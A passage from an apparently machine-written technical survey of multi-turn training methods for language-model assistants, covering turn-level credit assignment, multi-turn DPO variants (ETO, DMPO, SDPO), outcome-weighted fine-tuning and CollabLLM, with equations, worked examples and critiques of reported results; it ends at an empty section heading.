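Wang and colleagues, who treat the user's goal as hidden, start from the same final reward but divide it among the turns. Their method, Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization (ITPO), trains a scoring model alongside the policy. The scoring model $\pi_\phi$ is itself a language model, which begins as a copy of the policy. The score of turn $k$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the reply, summed over its tokens $y_{k,t}$:

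$$c_k = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid s_k, y_{k,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,t} \mid s_k, y_{k,<t})}.$$

This is the same log-ratio that serves as an implicit reward in DPO. Wang and colleagues add up the scores of all the turns and convert the total to a number between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma$. They train the scoring model so that this number matches the conversation's actual outcome, without labeling individual turns.

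The outcome of one conversation determines only the sum of its turns' scores, so any division of that sum among the turns fits equally well. The scoring model has to learn the division from patterns across conversations. If conversations that begin with a clarifying question tend to end well, the model can predict outcomes better by giving such questions a high score. It could therefore also give credit to a habit that accompanies success without causing it, such as a cheerful greeting.

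The stronger version, Norm-ITPO, uses the scores to share out the actual reward:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{c_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\lambda}}, \qquad r_k = w_k\, R(\tau).$$

For a conversation with turn scores of 2, 1 and 0, a final reward of 0.8 and $\lambda = 1$, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The weights are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the turns receive rewards of 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A very small $\lambda$ would give nearly all of the 0.8 to the first turn, and a very large one would give each turn about 0.27. Wang and colleagues also interpret each weight as the probability that its turn was decisive.

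During training, the total of the raw scores stayed positively related to the outcome, but the scale of that relationship drifted, which makes the scores hard for any network to learn from. The normalisation fixes this because the shares always add up to the real reward.

However, a share is not a Q-value. Two excellent replies in the same conversation have to split one reward, and a useful extra turn leaves less for the others. A bad reply in a successful conversation still gets a positive share, and every reply in a conversation that scores zero gets zero. Comparing each reply with other attempts at the same prompt corrects some of this, because a reply becomes more likely only if its share is above the average for that turn. But when Wang and colleagues use GRPO or RLOO, they judge each reply only by its own share, without counting the shares of the later turns it made possible. The policy-improvement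 theorem does not cover this procedure, so the support for it is experimental.

### ITPO's results and the check against people

The experiments covered mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical consultations. Qwen2.5-14B simulated a user who revealed information gradually, and the policy was the small Qwen2.5-3B. The table compares credit-assignment methods on mathematics accuracy, overlap with a target document (BLEU) and diagnosis score. The method with a value network used PPO, and all the methods below it in the table used RLOO.

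| Source of credit | Mathematics | Writing | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Value network | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| Final reward for every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random division of the reward | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Division by a judge model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Norm-ITPO did best on all three tasks. Dividing the reward at random did about as well as giving every turn the full reward, so dividing it does not help unless the division is informative. With GRPO, Norm-ITPO's lead over the judge model in mathematics shrank to half a point, and on writing it scored 42.8 to the judge model's 42.5. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

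The reported 34% improvement over outcome-only RLOO in mathematics is in a combined score that also penalises long replies. Accuracy alone rose by 12%. The published scores deduct about five points per thousand tokens, ten times the penalty stated in the paper, so a large part of the 34% comes from shorter conversations.

To check the turn scores, three human experts chose the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO's scores agreed with 48 of the 64 choices, while random scores would agree with about 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much stronger judge than the one used in training, agreed with 58. Wang and colleagues had trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge because calling a commercial model at every step would be too slow and expensive. Their results therefore favour ITPO over that judge, but a stronger one might well assign credit better than ITPO.

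### Cost, noise and the need for a user

No published study compares these three methods with one another. Jiang and colleagues discuss REFUEL but did not run it, and Wang and colleagues did not compare ITPO with either of the other two. The methods' requirements differ enough that the choice among them will often depend on what data a developer can get.

| | REFUEL | IterPO | ITPO |
|---|---|---|---|
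| Credit for a reply | Difference between two final rewards | Predicted final reward | Share of one final reward |
| User during training | Simulated, answers twice from one transcript | None between deployments | Simulated, needed throughout |
| Additional model to train | None | Q-model, refitted each round | Scoring model, updated with the policy |
| Main source of error | Chance events in the two endings | Replies unlike those in the logs | Wrong division among the turns |

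REFUEL generates the most conversation. In a five-turn dialogue with the turn picked at random, the second ending adds three replies on average, so each comparison takes an average of eight. CollabLLM, a system for training more active assistants, also scores a reply by simulating later turns. Generating more endings per reply would reduce the noise. In the earlier example, ten endings per reply would put the better reply ahead about 67% of the time instead of 56%, but generating the endings would take roughly ten times as much computation.

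IterPO gets more from each conversation because every reply in the log trains the Q-model, and scoring a new candidate takes only one prediction. Four rounds took between 3 and 27 hours on two graphics processors, depending on the game. However, if the Q-model overrates a certain kind of reply, it does so every time, so scoring more candidates doesn't average out the error. The main correction comes from the next deployment's logs, which means real customers encounter the mistake before the engineers do.

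ITPO needs only one ending per conversation, but it generates new conversations and updates a second language model throughout training. *DRIFT* (2026) avoids the repeated generation by sampling conversations once from a fixed policy and giving the more successful ones greater weight in ordinary fine-tuning. Training on these stored histories reintroduces the risk of covariate shift.

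## Preference optimisation on stored conversations

DPO learns from a stored file of preferred and rejected replies, so it doesn't need to generate new text during training. This would save even more work with conversations, since generating each one takes several replies and a user to respond to them. Suppose a developer has stored pairs of conversations about the tenant's broken heating and recorded which one in each pair a judge preferred. The developer could simply treat each conversation as one long reply and train on the pairs with DPO.

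### Why the normalising term no longer cancels

In single-turn DPO, the normalising term $Z$ drops out because both replies answer the same prompt. In a conversation, every turn has its own normalising term. The best KL-penalised policy at a given turn is

$$\pi^*(y \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,y)/\beta},$$

where $Q^*$ is the expected final reward, minus later KL penalties, if the model follows the best policy from then on. By turn three, one stored conversation may contain the tenant's answer to a question, and the other a wrong draft and a complaint. The two transcripts have different values of $Z(s)$, so comparing the third replies leaves both terms in the loss. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, give this as the reason why DPO does not carry over to several turns.

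Adding up all the turns removes most of the problem. Write $h_k$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the reply at turn $k$. At the optimum, $\beta h_k$ equals $Q^*(s_k,y_k) - V^*(s_k)$, because $\beta \log Z(s_k)$ is the value $V^*(s_k)$ of the transcript. The Q-value at one turn is also the average of the values that may follow at the next. In the sum over turns, the terms therefore largely cancel one another, leaving

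$$R(\tau) = \beta \sum_{k=1}^{T} h_k + V^*(s_1) + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \big[V^*(s_{k+1}) - Q^*(s_k, y_k)\big].$$

Both conversations in a pair start from the same message, so $V^*(s_1)$ cancels. Each term in square brackets measures luck by comparing the value of the transcript after the user's message with the average value over all the messages the user might have sent. If the user always responded the same way to the same transcript, these terms would be zero, and the summed log-ratios would give the difference in reward exactly, even for conversations of different lengths.

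Real users are less predictable, so a conversation's reward can depend more on luck than on how well the model chose its replies. In the earlier example, writing the letter at once earns a reward of 1 if the tenant wanted a repair (probability 0.6) and 0.6 otherwise, while asking first always earns 0.9. If one conversation of each kind is paired, the one with the immediate letter has the higher reward 60% of the time, although its average reward is lower (0.84 against 0.90). Most pairs would therefore make the model more likely to guess what the tenant wants.

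The luck terms would not matter if judges rated how good the chatbot's decisions were given what it knew at the time, as in the regret account of Knox and colleagues. But a judge who reads a finished conversation sees that the first letter was correct, and may not think about the tenants for whom the same letter would have been wrong.

### Adding up every turn

The luck terms are smallest when a computer program takes the user's place, because a program usually prints the same output each time it runs. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models that solve mathematics problems by writing code, reading its output and continuing. Their theory allows for random responses, but their main practical change to DPO is to mask the tool's output, so that the loss counts only the probabilities of the model's own text. Without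 masking, training would also teach the model to predict the tool's output.

Xiong and colleagues labelled solutions with the right final answer as preferred and collected new preference pairs as the model improved. Gemma-1.1-it-7B, already fine-tuned on worked solutions, went from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH. The newer Gemma-2-it-9B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH.

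Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, use the same kind of sum for agents that shop on a simulated website, run science experiments in a text world or do simulated household chores. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), first trains a model to imitate expert runs. The model then attempts each training task once. If its reward differs from the expert's, the two runs form a pair, and training minimises

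$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ETO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{k=1}^{T_w} h_k^w - \beta \sum_{k=1}^{T_l} h_k^l\right)\right],$$

where $w$ marks the run with the higher reward and $l$ the other. The improved model can then produce new failures for another round.

With Llama-2-7B, ETO raised the average reward on shopping tasks from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100, and on unfamiliar science tasks from 53.0 to 65.0. PPO scored 51.7 on those science tasks and did far worse on household chores, where the model was rewarded only for finishing. Song and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to its instability.

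ETO's loss lowers the probability of every reply in the losing run. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the errors began at the first turn. If the chatbot asks the tenant a useful question, writes a good letter and then misstates a deadline, the judge may reject the conversation because of the deadline. ETO will then make the useful question less likely too. With many pairs, good replies should appear more often on the winning side, but this takes a lot of data.

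### Giving early turns more weight

Shi and colleagues change the KL penalty so that the normalising term becomes a constant. Their method, direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), limits how far training can change the mix of situations and replies that the model produces. This mix is the state-action occupancy measure:

$$d^{\pi}(s,y) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\, P(s_k = s,\, y_k = y \mid \pi).$$

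It gives the share of all turns, with later turns discounted by $\gamma$, in which the model has transcript $s$ and writes reply $y$. Shi and colleagues expect this penalty to lead the model back to familiar transcripts after it has strayed from them, which would reduce the harm from covariate shift.

If every turn has a reward $r(s,y)$, the best mix is proportional to $d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,y)\,e^{r(s,y)/\beta}$. One constant $Z$ normalises the whole mix, so it no longer depends on the transcript. It still enters once for each turn, however, and a five-turn conversation has more copies of it than a three-turn one. DMPO therefore divides each conversation's discounted total by $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, the sum of its discounts. The copies of $Z$ then cancel, as do the user's probabilities, which are the same for the trained and the reference policy. The loss is

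$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{k=1}^{T_w} \phi(k,T_w)\, h_k^w - \beta \sum_{k=1}^{T_l} \phi(k,T_l)\, h_k^l\right)\right], \qquad \phi(k,T) = \frac{\gamma^{k-1}\,(1-\gamma^{T-k+1})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

For three turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the normalised discounts are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. But the model can reach a later turn only by writing the earlier replies, so each reply's weight is the sum of the discounts for its own turn and every later one. The weights are therefore 1, 0.63 and 0.30. In the tenant's conversation, the opening question has more than three times the weight of the final letter. With $\gamma$ close to zero, only the first reply counts and DMPO becomes single-turn DPO.

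Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on the same tasks and with the same base model as ETO. The table gives average rewards out of 100.

| Method and who ran it | Shopping | Science, familiar tasks | Science, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, Song and colleagues | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 |
| ETO, Song and colleagues | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| Imitation only, Shi and colleagues | 63.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
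| ETO, Shi and colleagues | 69.8 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| DMPO, Shi and colleagues | 70.1 | 72.4 | 61.7 |

DMPO beat the rerun of ETO, but by a clear margin only on familiar science tasks. The original ETO results on science are higher than DMPO's. The two teams' imitation models also differed by more than ten points on familiar science tasks, so results from different teams are hard to compare.

In a second test, the rejected runs were full of repeated actions and meaningless words. DMPO did better than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, usually by less than two points. A smaller $\gamma$ worked best on this noisy data, probably because it gives little weight to the late turns, where a failing agent is more likely to be repeating itself. With cleaner data, a larger $\gamma$ worked better.

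DMPO is still in use. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a small model that carries out command-line tasks, which raised the model's average success rate from 13.66% to 14.49%. The model improved on two benchmarks and got slightly worse on the third.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best mix in their derivation may be impossible to produce, because each transcript contains all the earlier ones. If only the last turn has a reward, the formula makes successful last turns more common without an equal increase in the first turns that lead to them, but every last turn needs its own first turn. Shi and colleagues conclude that in changing multi-turn environments "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective" and call DMPO a good approximation. This is too pessimistic for a fully predictable environment, where the plain sum of log-ratios is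 exact for the ordinary KL penalty.

### Starting from the faulty turn

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, keep the pairwise loss but change which turns enter it. Their method, segment-level direct preference optimisation, works on conversations between two agents with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller. It builds each pair in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a conversation that scored poorly and picks the turn where a better reply would have mattered most.
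2. The model returns to the transcript before that turn and holds five new conversations from there. The best one is kept if it beats the original.
3. GPT-4o picks the part of the better conversation that made the difference, usually three messages long.
4. A part of the same length from the original, starting at the faulty turn, becomes the rejected half.

The SDPO loss sums $\beta h_k$ over each segment with equal weights. In the conversation with the misstated deadline, SDPO excludes the question and the letter, because they come before the faulty turn, and also excludes the closing pleasantries. REFUEL, by contrast, restarts from a random turn.

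Ma and colleagues tested the method on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. GPT-4o scored how fully the agent achieved its goal (0 to 10) and how the characters' relationship fared (−5 to 5). The average in the last column also includes conversations with GPT-4o-mini.

| Training | Goal, with itself | Relationship, with itself | Goal, with GPT-4o | Relationship, with GPT-4o | Average |
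|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 2.78 | 5.16 |
| DPO on the faulty turn | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 | 2.97 | 5.34 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 3.37 | 8.00 | 2.98 | 5.43 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 | 3.03 | 5.45 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 3.16 | 5.63 |

SDPO came first in every column, and again when Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Mistral model. DMPO and ETO scored almost the same, so DMPO's extra weight on early turns made little difference in these dialogues. SDPO's lead was largest when the trained model talked to a copy of itself.

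The scores come from a single test run. Ma and colleagues say that results were stable but give no margins of error. GPT-4o found the faults, chose the segments, served as a conversation partner in training and testing, and also scored the results. Ma and colleagues cite its close agreement with human ratings on these two scales. Three of them also checked 40 of its choices by hand. On average, they judged that it had picked the wrong turn as faulty in only two cases, though they could not decide about a quarter of them. No people took part in the conversations or compared the trained models.

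### Does equal length settle the matter?

Ma and colleagues also claim a firmer theoretical basis than DMPO, to which they make two objections. The first is that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and again when it adds up the rewards. This objection seems mistaken, because the discount inside the occupancy measure is the same for the trained and the reference policy. It therefore cancels in their ratio, and only the second discount affects the loss.

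Their stronger objection is that Shi and colleagues divide by length without proving that this is valid. Dividing by length assumes that judges compare averages per turn instead of totals. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single reward of 0.8 at the end counts as 0.24 in a three-turn conversation and 0.13 in a five-turn one. A judge might well prefer the shorter conversation, but Shi and colleagues give no evidence that judges discount length in this way.

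SDPO avoids the division by making both segments equally long, so that they contain the same number of copies of $Z$. However, its loss does not follow from its derivation. The derivation uses DMPO's occupancy measure, which counts the first reply of a three-turn segment three times, the second twice and the third once. The loss should therefore weight the replies 3 : 2 : 1, as DMPO's does without a discount, but SDPO weights them equally. It also starts from the same ideal mix, which may be impossible to produce.

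The sum over turns from the start of this section gives SDPO a better justification. Applied to a segment, it shows that equally weighted log-ratios compare the expected outcomes after the two segments' last replies, apart from luck. The segments can differ in length because the values cancel between neighbouring turns. A shorter segment also contains less luck because it has fewer user messages, but making the two segments equal in length does not reduce the luck that remains.

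In practice, the results depended heavily on segment length. In self-chat, three rejected and three preferred turns gave a goal score of 8.40, and five of each gave 8.34. With one rejected and three preferred turns, the score fell to 7.77, below the imitation model. With three rejected turns and one preferred, or five rejected and three preferred, training broke down and the model could no longer hold a conversation. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the leftover copies of $Z$. A simpler explanation also fits: when the rejected side has more turns, as in both breakdowns, the model can reduce the loss by making all its replies less likely, including the good ones. Using every turn from the faulty one to the end gave 8.19 even though the lengths differed, so unequal lengths do not always ruin training.

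Letting GPT-4o choose the segment length gave the best score, 8.56. But it chose three for 89% of pairs, so the training data can't have differed much from the data with the length fixed at three. Either the other 11% mattered a lot or the 0.16 difference between the two scores is within the noise of one run. For comparison, SDPO leads ETO by 0.27 in the same column.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) deals with unequal lengths by matching similar moments in two attempts at a task, for example where the agent used the same tool with similar notes in its memory. The loss then compares the replies at each matched pair. Comparing only whole attempts gave 21.3% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and adding the matched moments raised the score to 36.2%. An online method based on GRPO scored 33.1%. The matching method remained slightly behind the online method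 on one of four benchmarks until a further change gave more weight to pairs that were hard for the model.

### Generating once and weighting by outcome

*DRIFT*, published in May 2026, drops pairs and instead fine-tunes on conversations generated once, weighted by their success. The justification again starts from the KL-penalised objective, whose best distribution over whole conversations is

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

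Reinforcement learning moves the model towards $p^*$ by sampling from the current model after every update. DRIFT measures the distance in the opposite direction, as an average over $p^*$. It can estimate this average from stored conversations sampled from the reference model by giving each one the weight $e^{R(\tau)/\beta}/Z$. Both directions lead to the same trained model if the model can represent $p^*$ exactly, and they nearly agree when the model is close to $p^*$.

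The experiments used mathematics problems with an automatic checker. After a wrong answer, the model received a fixed message telling it to think again, up to five attempts in total. Success at attempt $L$ earned a reward of $0.9^{L-1}$, and repeated answers were penalised. As an example with $\beta = 0.1$, three conversations on the same problem succeed at the first, second and third attempts, and a fourth fails with five different answers. Their rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0, and their weights are 2.64, 0.97, 0.39 and 0.0001, so the failed conversation has practically no influence.

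The table gives the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three mathematics tests and three general ones. UFO is an online reinforcement learning method for the same setting.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 64.8 | 48.1 |
| Stored conversations, equal weights | 54.9 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| UFO | 60.2 | 67.9 | 56.1 |
| DRIFT | 60.5 | 68.3 | 55.6 |

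DRIFT matched online training, and its training time grew only slightly with the number of turns, while UFO became much slower. The comparison with equal weights somewhat overstates DRIFT's advantage, because the equal-weights version also imitates the wrong answers in failed conversations. Another weakness is that the general tests are multiple-choice. Two of the three have only four options, so a model that never repeated a wrong letter would always succeed on those two within five attempts. On mathematics alone, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 49.5% of problems with DRIFT, 48.5% with UFO and 46.7% with equal weights.

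DRIFT assumes that the feedback is fixed and predictable. In the tenant example, where it is not, the weights would favour the wrong first reply. With $\beta = 0.1$, an immediate letter has an average weight of $0.6\,e^{10} + 0.4\,e^{6}$, or about 13,400 before normalisation, and a question has a weight of $e^9$, or about 8,100. Weighted imitation would therefore favour the letter by about 1.65 to 1, although the Q-values favour the question by 1.8 to 1. The error arises because the formula for $p^*$ changes the mix of tenants, which the chatbot cannot control, as well as the chatbot's replies. After weighting, 99% of the tenants who received an immediate letter wanted a repair, compared with 60% in reality.

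DRIFT trains only the last reply of each conversation, because every earlier answer in its setting was wrong. A clarifying question is never the last reply, so it would get no training. DRIFT leaves unpredictable users, human preferences and open-ended dialogue to future work.

### Deciding how much to trust a synthetic conversation

If real conversations are scarce, a developer can have a language model generate more, but the quality of these synthetic conversations varies. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BOOST, a method that learns a weight for each conversation, real or synthetic. An inner level trains the model on the weighted mixture, and an outer level adjusts the weights so that the resulting model does better on a small set of real conversations held back for validation. A conversation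 gains weight if training on it improves the model's results on that set, regardless of how good the conversation looks.

The weights involve a trade-off, which Verma and colleagues express through the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where the weights $w_i$ sum to one. A hundred equally weighted conversations have an effective sample size of 100. If ten of them share all the weight equally, it drops to 10, and the model is more likely to learn quirks of those ten. Adding synthetic conversations raises the effective sample size but may teach the model about situations that real users never bring to it.

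BOOST learns from numerical rewards instead of preference pairs. The tasks were a game of twenty questions, selling a car and shopping on a simulated website. The model to be trained also wrote the synthetic conversations, continuing real ones from their first two steps. The table shows average rewards when there was little real data and a model predicted the rewards still to come. The reward scales differ between tasks.

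| Task and model | Real data, equal weights | Real and synthetic, equal weights | Real data, learned weights | BOOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Llama-3-8B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Car sales, GPT-2 | 26.7 | 31.1 | 36.3 | 40.9 |
| Twenty questions, GPT-2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

BOOST came first in all eight settings with little data and in 11 of 14 overall. Adding synthetic conversations with equal weights lowered the average in eight of the 14, though often by less than the margin of error. Much of BOOST's gain came from weighting the real conversations. With learned weights, the synthetic conversations helped in three of the six settings with plenty of real data and hurt in the other three.

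Part of the gain may come from the validation conversations, because the published algorithm also trains the model directly on them. They come from the same categories as the test conversations, such as the same car brands. A rival method that used the same validation data but learned only two weights, one for all real and one for all synthetic conversations, scored 41.6 on car sales against BOOST's 40.9. BOOST did better in the other five comparisons.

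A strong model's judgement was no substitute for BOOST's weighting. When Claude Opus 4.8 identified poor synthetic conversations and reduced their weight, the results were about the same as with equal weights on shopping and twenty questions, and much worse on car sales. BOOST tended to favour synthetic conversations that resembled real ones, but the correlation was weak for shopping (0.10 in magnitude) and moderate for car sales (0.49). Like ETO, BOOST treats each conversation as a unit, so it also reduces the weight of a good question in an otherwise poor conversation.

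### When fresh conversations are needed

Few of these methods rely only on old data from other sources. ETO uses stored expert runs, but the failures come from the model itself. Xiong, Truong and their colleagues generate new attempts during training. SDPO and DRIFT can each work from one round of generation, but the model to be trained, or its starting version, helps generate the data.

Stored conversations written by a stronger model can be worse training data than a model's own, even when they are better conversations. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write the preferred conversations for SDPO instead of the model being trained. These conversations scored higher than the model's own, but training on them gave a goal score of 8.11 in self-chat, compared with 8.42 for training on the model's own. The model assigned much lower probability to GPT-4-turbo's replies than to the rejected ones,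 which Ma and colleagues suggest as the cause.

Stored data also has to contain the behaviour that training is meant to encourage. DRIFT generates 16 conversations per problem. If a chatbot asks a clarifying question in one conversation out of a hundred, 85% of these sets of 16 will contain no clarifying question, and weighting the conversations differently cannot add one. Generating a new set halfway through training raised DRIFT's average on the 3-billion-parameter model only from 60.5% to 61.2%, so on these short tasks the first set had covered most of what was useful. Switching to online training for the second half gave 62.5%, more than either method achieved alone with the same number of training steps.

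One round of generation is often enough when the model wrote the conversations itself, the conversations are short and the responses are predictable. The case for fresh conversations gets stronger as training changes what the model says early in a conversation, because the stored user messages were written in response to replies the model would no longer give. ETO, DMPO and SDPO, like REFUEL, need two conversations from the same starting point, so a company's logs alone are not enough for them.

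## Training assistants to ask, suggest and refine

Current models ask few clarifying questions, so multi-turn training has few to reinforce. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask what the user means. They asked even less often when a question came with background passages.

Asking matters most when users can't put everything they want into one message. In the sharded tests of Laban and colleagues, the full instruction existed from the start, and spreading it over several turns only did harm. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested users who couldn't give a full instruction at the start. Language models played parents, head teachers and officials who wanted new start times for ten schools in San Francisco, where 59,049 schedules were possible. The same assistant found the best schedule for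 its simulated user 65% of the time in conversation but 17% of the time in a single exchange, even though the user tried to share all the relevant information at once. One likely reason is that people discover some of their preferences only when they see a proposal.

### The multiturn-aware reward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, train a model to hold this kind of conversation. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal $g$ that the assistant cannot see, such as an article the user wants to end up with. For each candidate reply, the program simulates several continuations of the conversation, scores each one and takes the average. The result is the multiturn-aware reward:

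$$\mathrm{MR}(s_k, y_k, g) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau \mid g) \mid s_k, y_k\big].$$

This is the Q-value of the reply for a user with goal $g$. The score for each continuation has three parts:

$$R(\tau \mid g) = S(\tau, g) - \min\big(\lambda N(\tau),\, 1\big) + J(\tau).$$

$S$ measures success at the task, for example how closely the document matches the target article or whether a program passes its tests. $N$ is the number of tokens the user must read and write, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. $J$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was, and no human ratings are used during training.

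Suppose the program continues a conversation about a document three times after the same reply. The task scores are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.35, the lengths are 2,000, 3,000 and 2,500 tokens, and the interactivity ratings are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the value used for documents, the three totals are 1.20, 0.50 and 0.60, and the reply's reward is their average, 0.77. For code and mathematics, Wu and colleagues penalize each token five times as heavily, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens.

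Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the program stops after a window of $w$ further turns. With $w = 0$, it scores the reply immediately. Wu and colleagues compared windows of zero to three turns on document writing, using the same three reward terms. Looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity, and longer windows generally helped more. They settled on $w = 2$ with three continuations as a compromise, which adds up to six exchanges for every reply scored. Their training conversations averaged about five turns, so two turns cover much of what remains. But with this window, a question at turn one gets no credit if its answer becomes useful only at turn five.

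Wu and colleagues generated the first training data by having GPT-4o write several candidate replies at each turn and continuing the conversation from the reply with the highest reward. They collected 500 such conversations each for documents, code and mathematics. They trained Llama-3.1-8B either to imitate the best replies or, using DPO, to prefer the best replies to the worst. They then trained the imitation model further with PPO and the DPO model with online DPO, in both cases on the model's own replies.

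The three continuations of a reply share one hidden goal, so averaging their scores cannot remove the luck of a correct guess. This luck can again favour writing a letter immediately over asking a question. The interactivity rating works against this by favouring replies that ask questions.

Wu and colleagues argue that earlier multi-turn methods learn only correlations between replies and outcomes, whereas theirs estimates a reply's causal effect. That criticism is fair for methods that learn from logs, but not for REFUEL, which also tries different replies from the same transcript.

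### Two replies about a text file

In one test conversation, the user wants a Python function that tokenises a text file (splits it into words) using the NLTK library. A model without the new training replies with a complete function, which also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words such as "the", none of which the user requested. CollabLLM replies with questions about the choice of tokeniser, error handling and the installation of NLTK.

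A judge that grades immediate helpfulness scores A higher. It is told to grade only the reply itself, on fit to the request, usefulness and clarity, and A looks more complete by these standards. The multiturn-aware reward is higher for B, especially with a window of two or three turns. After reply A, the simulated user objects to the extra steps, but the final function still incorrectly drops the common words. After reply B, the user's answers lead to a function that passes every test.

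If task success were measured immediately, both replies would score zero, because A's code is wrong and B contains no solution. When Wu and colleagues added the length and interactivity terms, still without looking ahead, B scored slightly higher. Most of B's advantage therefore appears only after the user answers. They chose this conversation as an illustration, and it does not show how often the two scores disagree.

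### Results with simulated users

The table shows results on new tasks, again with GPT-4o-mini as the user. Document scores measure overlap with the target article (BLEU), coding scores are the percentage of programs that passed their tests, and the remaining task scores are the percentage of correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated interactivity, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Documents | Code | Mathematics | Interactivity in the three areas |
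|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46, 22, 44 |
| Original, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62, 34, 46 |
| CollabLLM, imitation | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68, 42, 58 |
| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78, 41, 52 |
| CollabLLM, DPO on stored data | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82, 47, 50 |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92, 52, 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the original model with instructions to ask questions. In absolute terms, the gains are 1.8 points on documents, 2 on code and 4 on mathematics. The mathematics gain amounts to eight more correct answers on 200 problems, which could easily be chance, and the trained model still failed on five problems out of six. The evidence that training helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps, because all four trained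 versions beat both untrained ones in all three areas. Conversations also became 8 to 18% shorter.

The largest reported gain, 46.3%, is in interactivity. One of the three percentages behind this average uses the wrong baseline, and correcting it lowers the average to about 44%. Even the corrected number is hard to interpret, because training rewarded interactivity directly. The judge was told to give its top rating only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". If the three terms of the reward count equally, as in the formula, about nine-tenths of the reward gain on documents came from this rating and a twentieth from better documents.

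### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model told to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They made notes, exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, and rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

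According to the published summary, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The 17.6% appears to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of the people who used CollabLLM rated their document 9 or higher, compared with 39.3% for the original model. These percentages fit groups of about 60 people, which would give the difference a margin of error of about 18 points. Conversations took 28 minutes on average, including breaks, so CollabLLM saved around three minutes. It took 15.6% less time than the model that had only been told to ask questions.

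Ratings during the session support the idea that looking ahead helps. They fell between turns six and nine with the original model but kept rising with CollabLLM. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", though someone else had to repeat information to it.

The participants rated documents they had just spent half an hour helping to write, and no independent reader compared the results. People who have answered many questions about a text may like it more because it contains more of their own ideas. Each person took part in only one session, so the study does not show whether they would still welcome the questions after a month or become better writers. Questions can also make a conversation longer, but this drawback is hard to see when every conversation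 must last at least eight exchanges. Wu and colleagues trained only a model with 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might ask better questions, or guess well enough to need fewer.

### Asking when the request is clear

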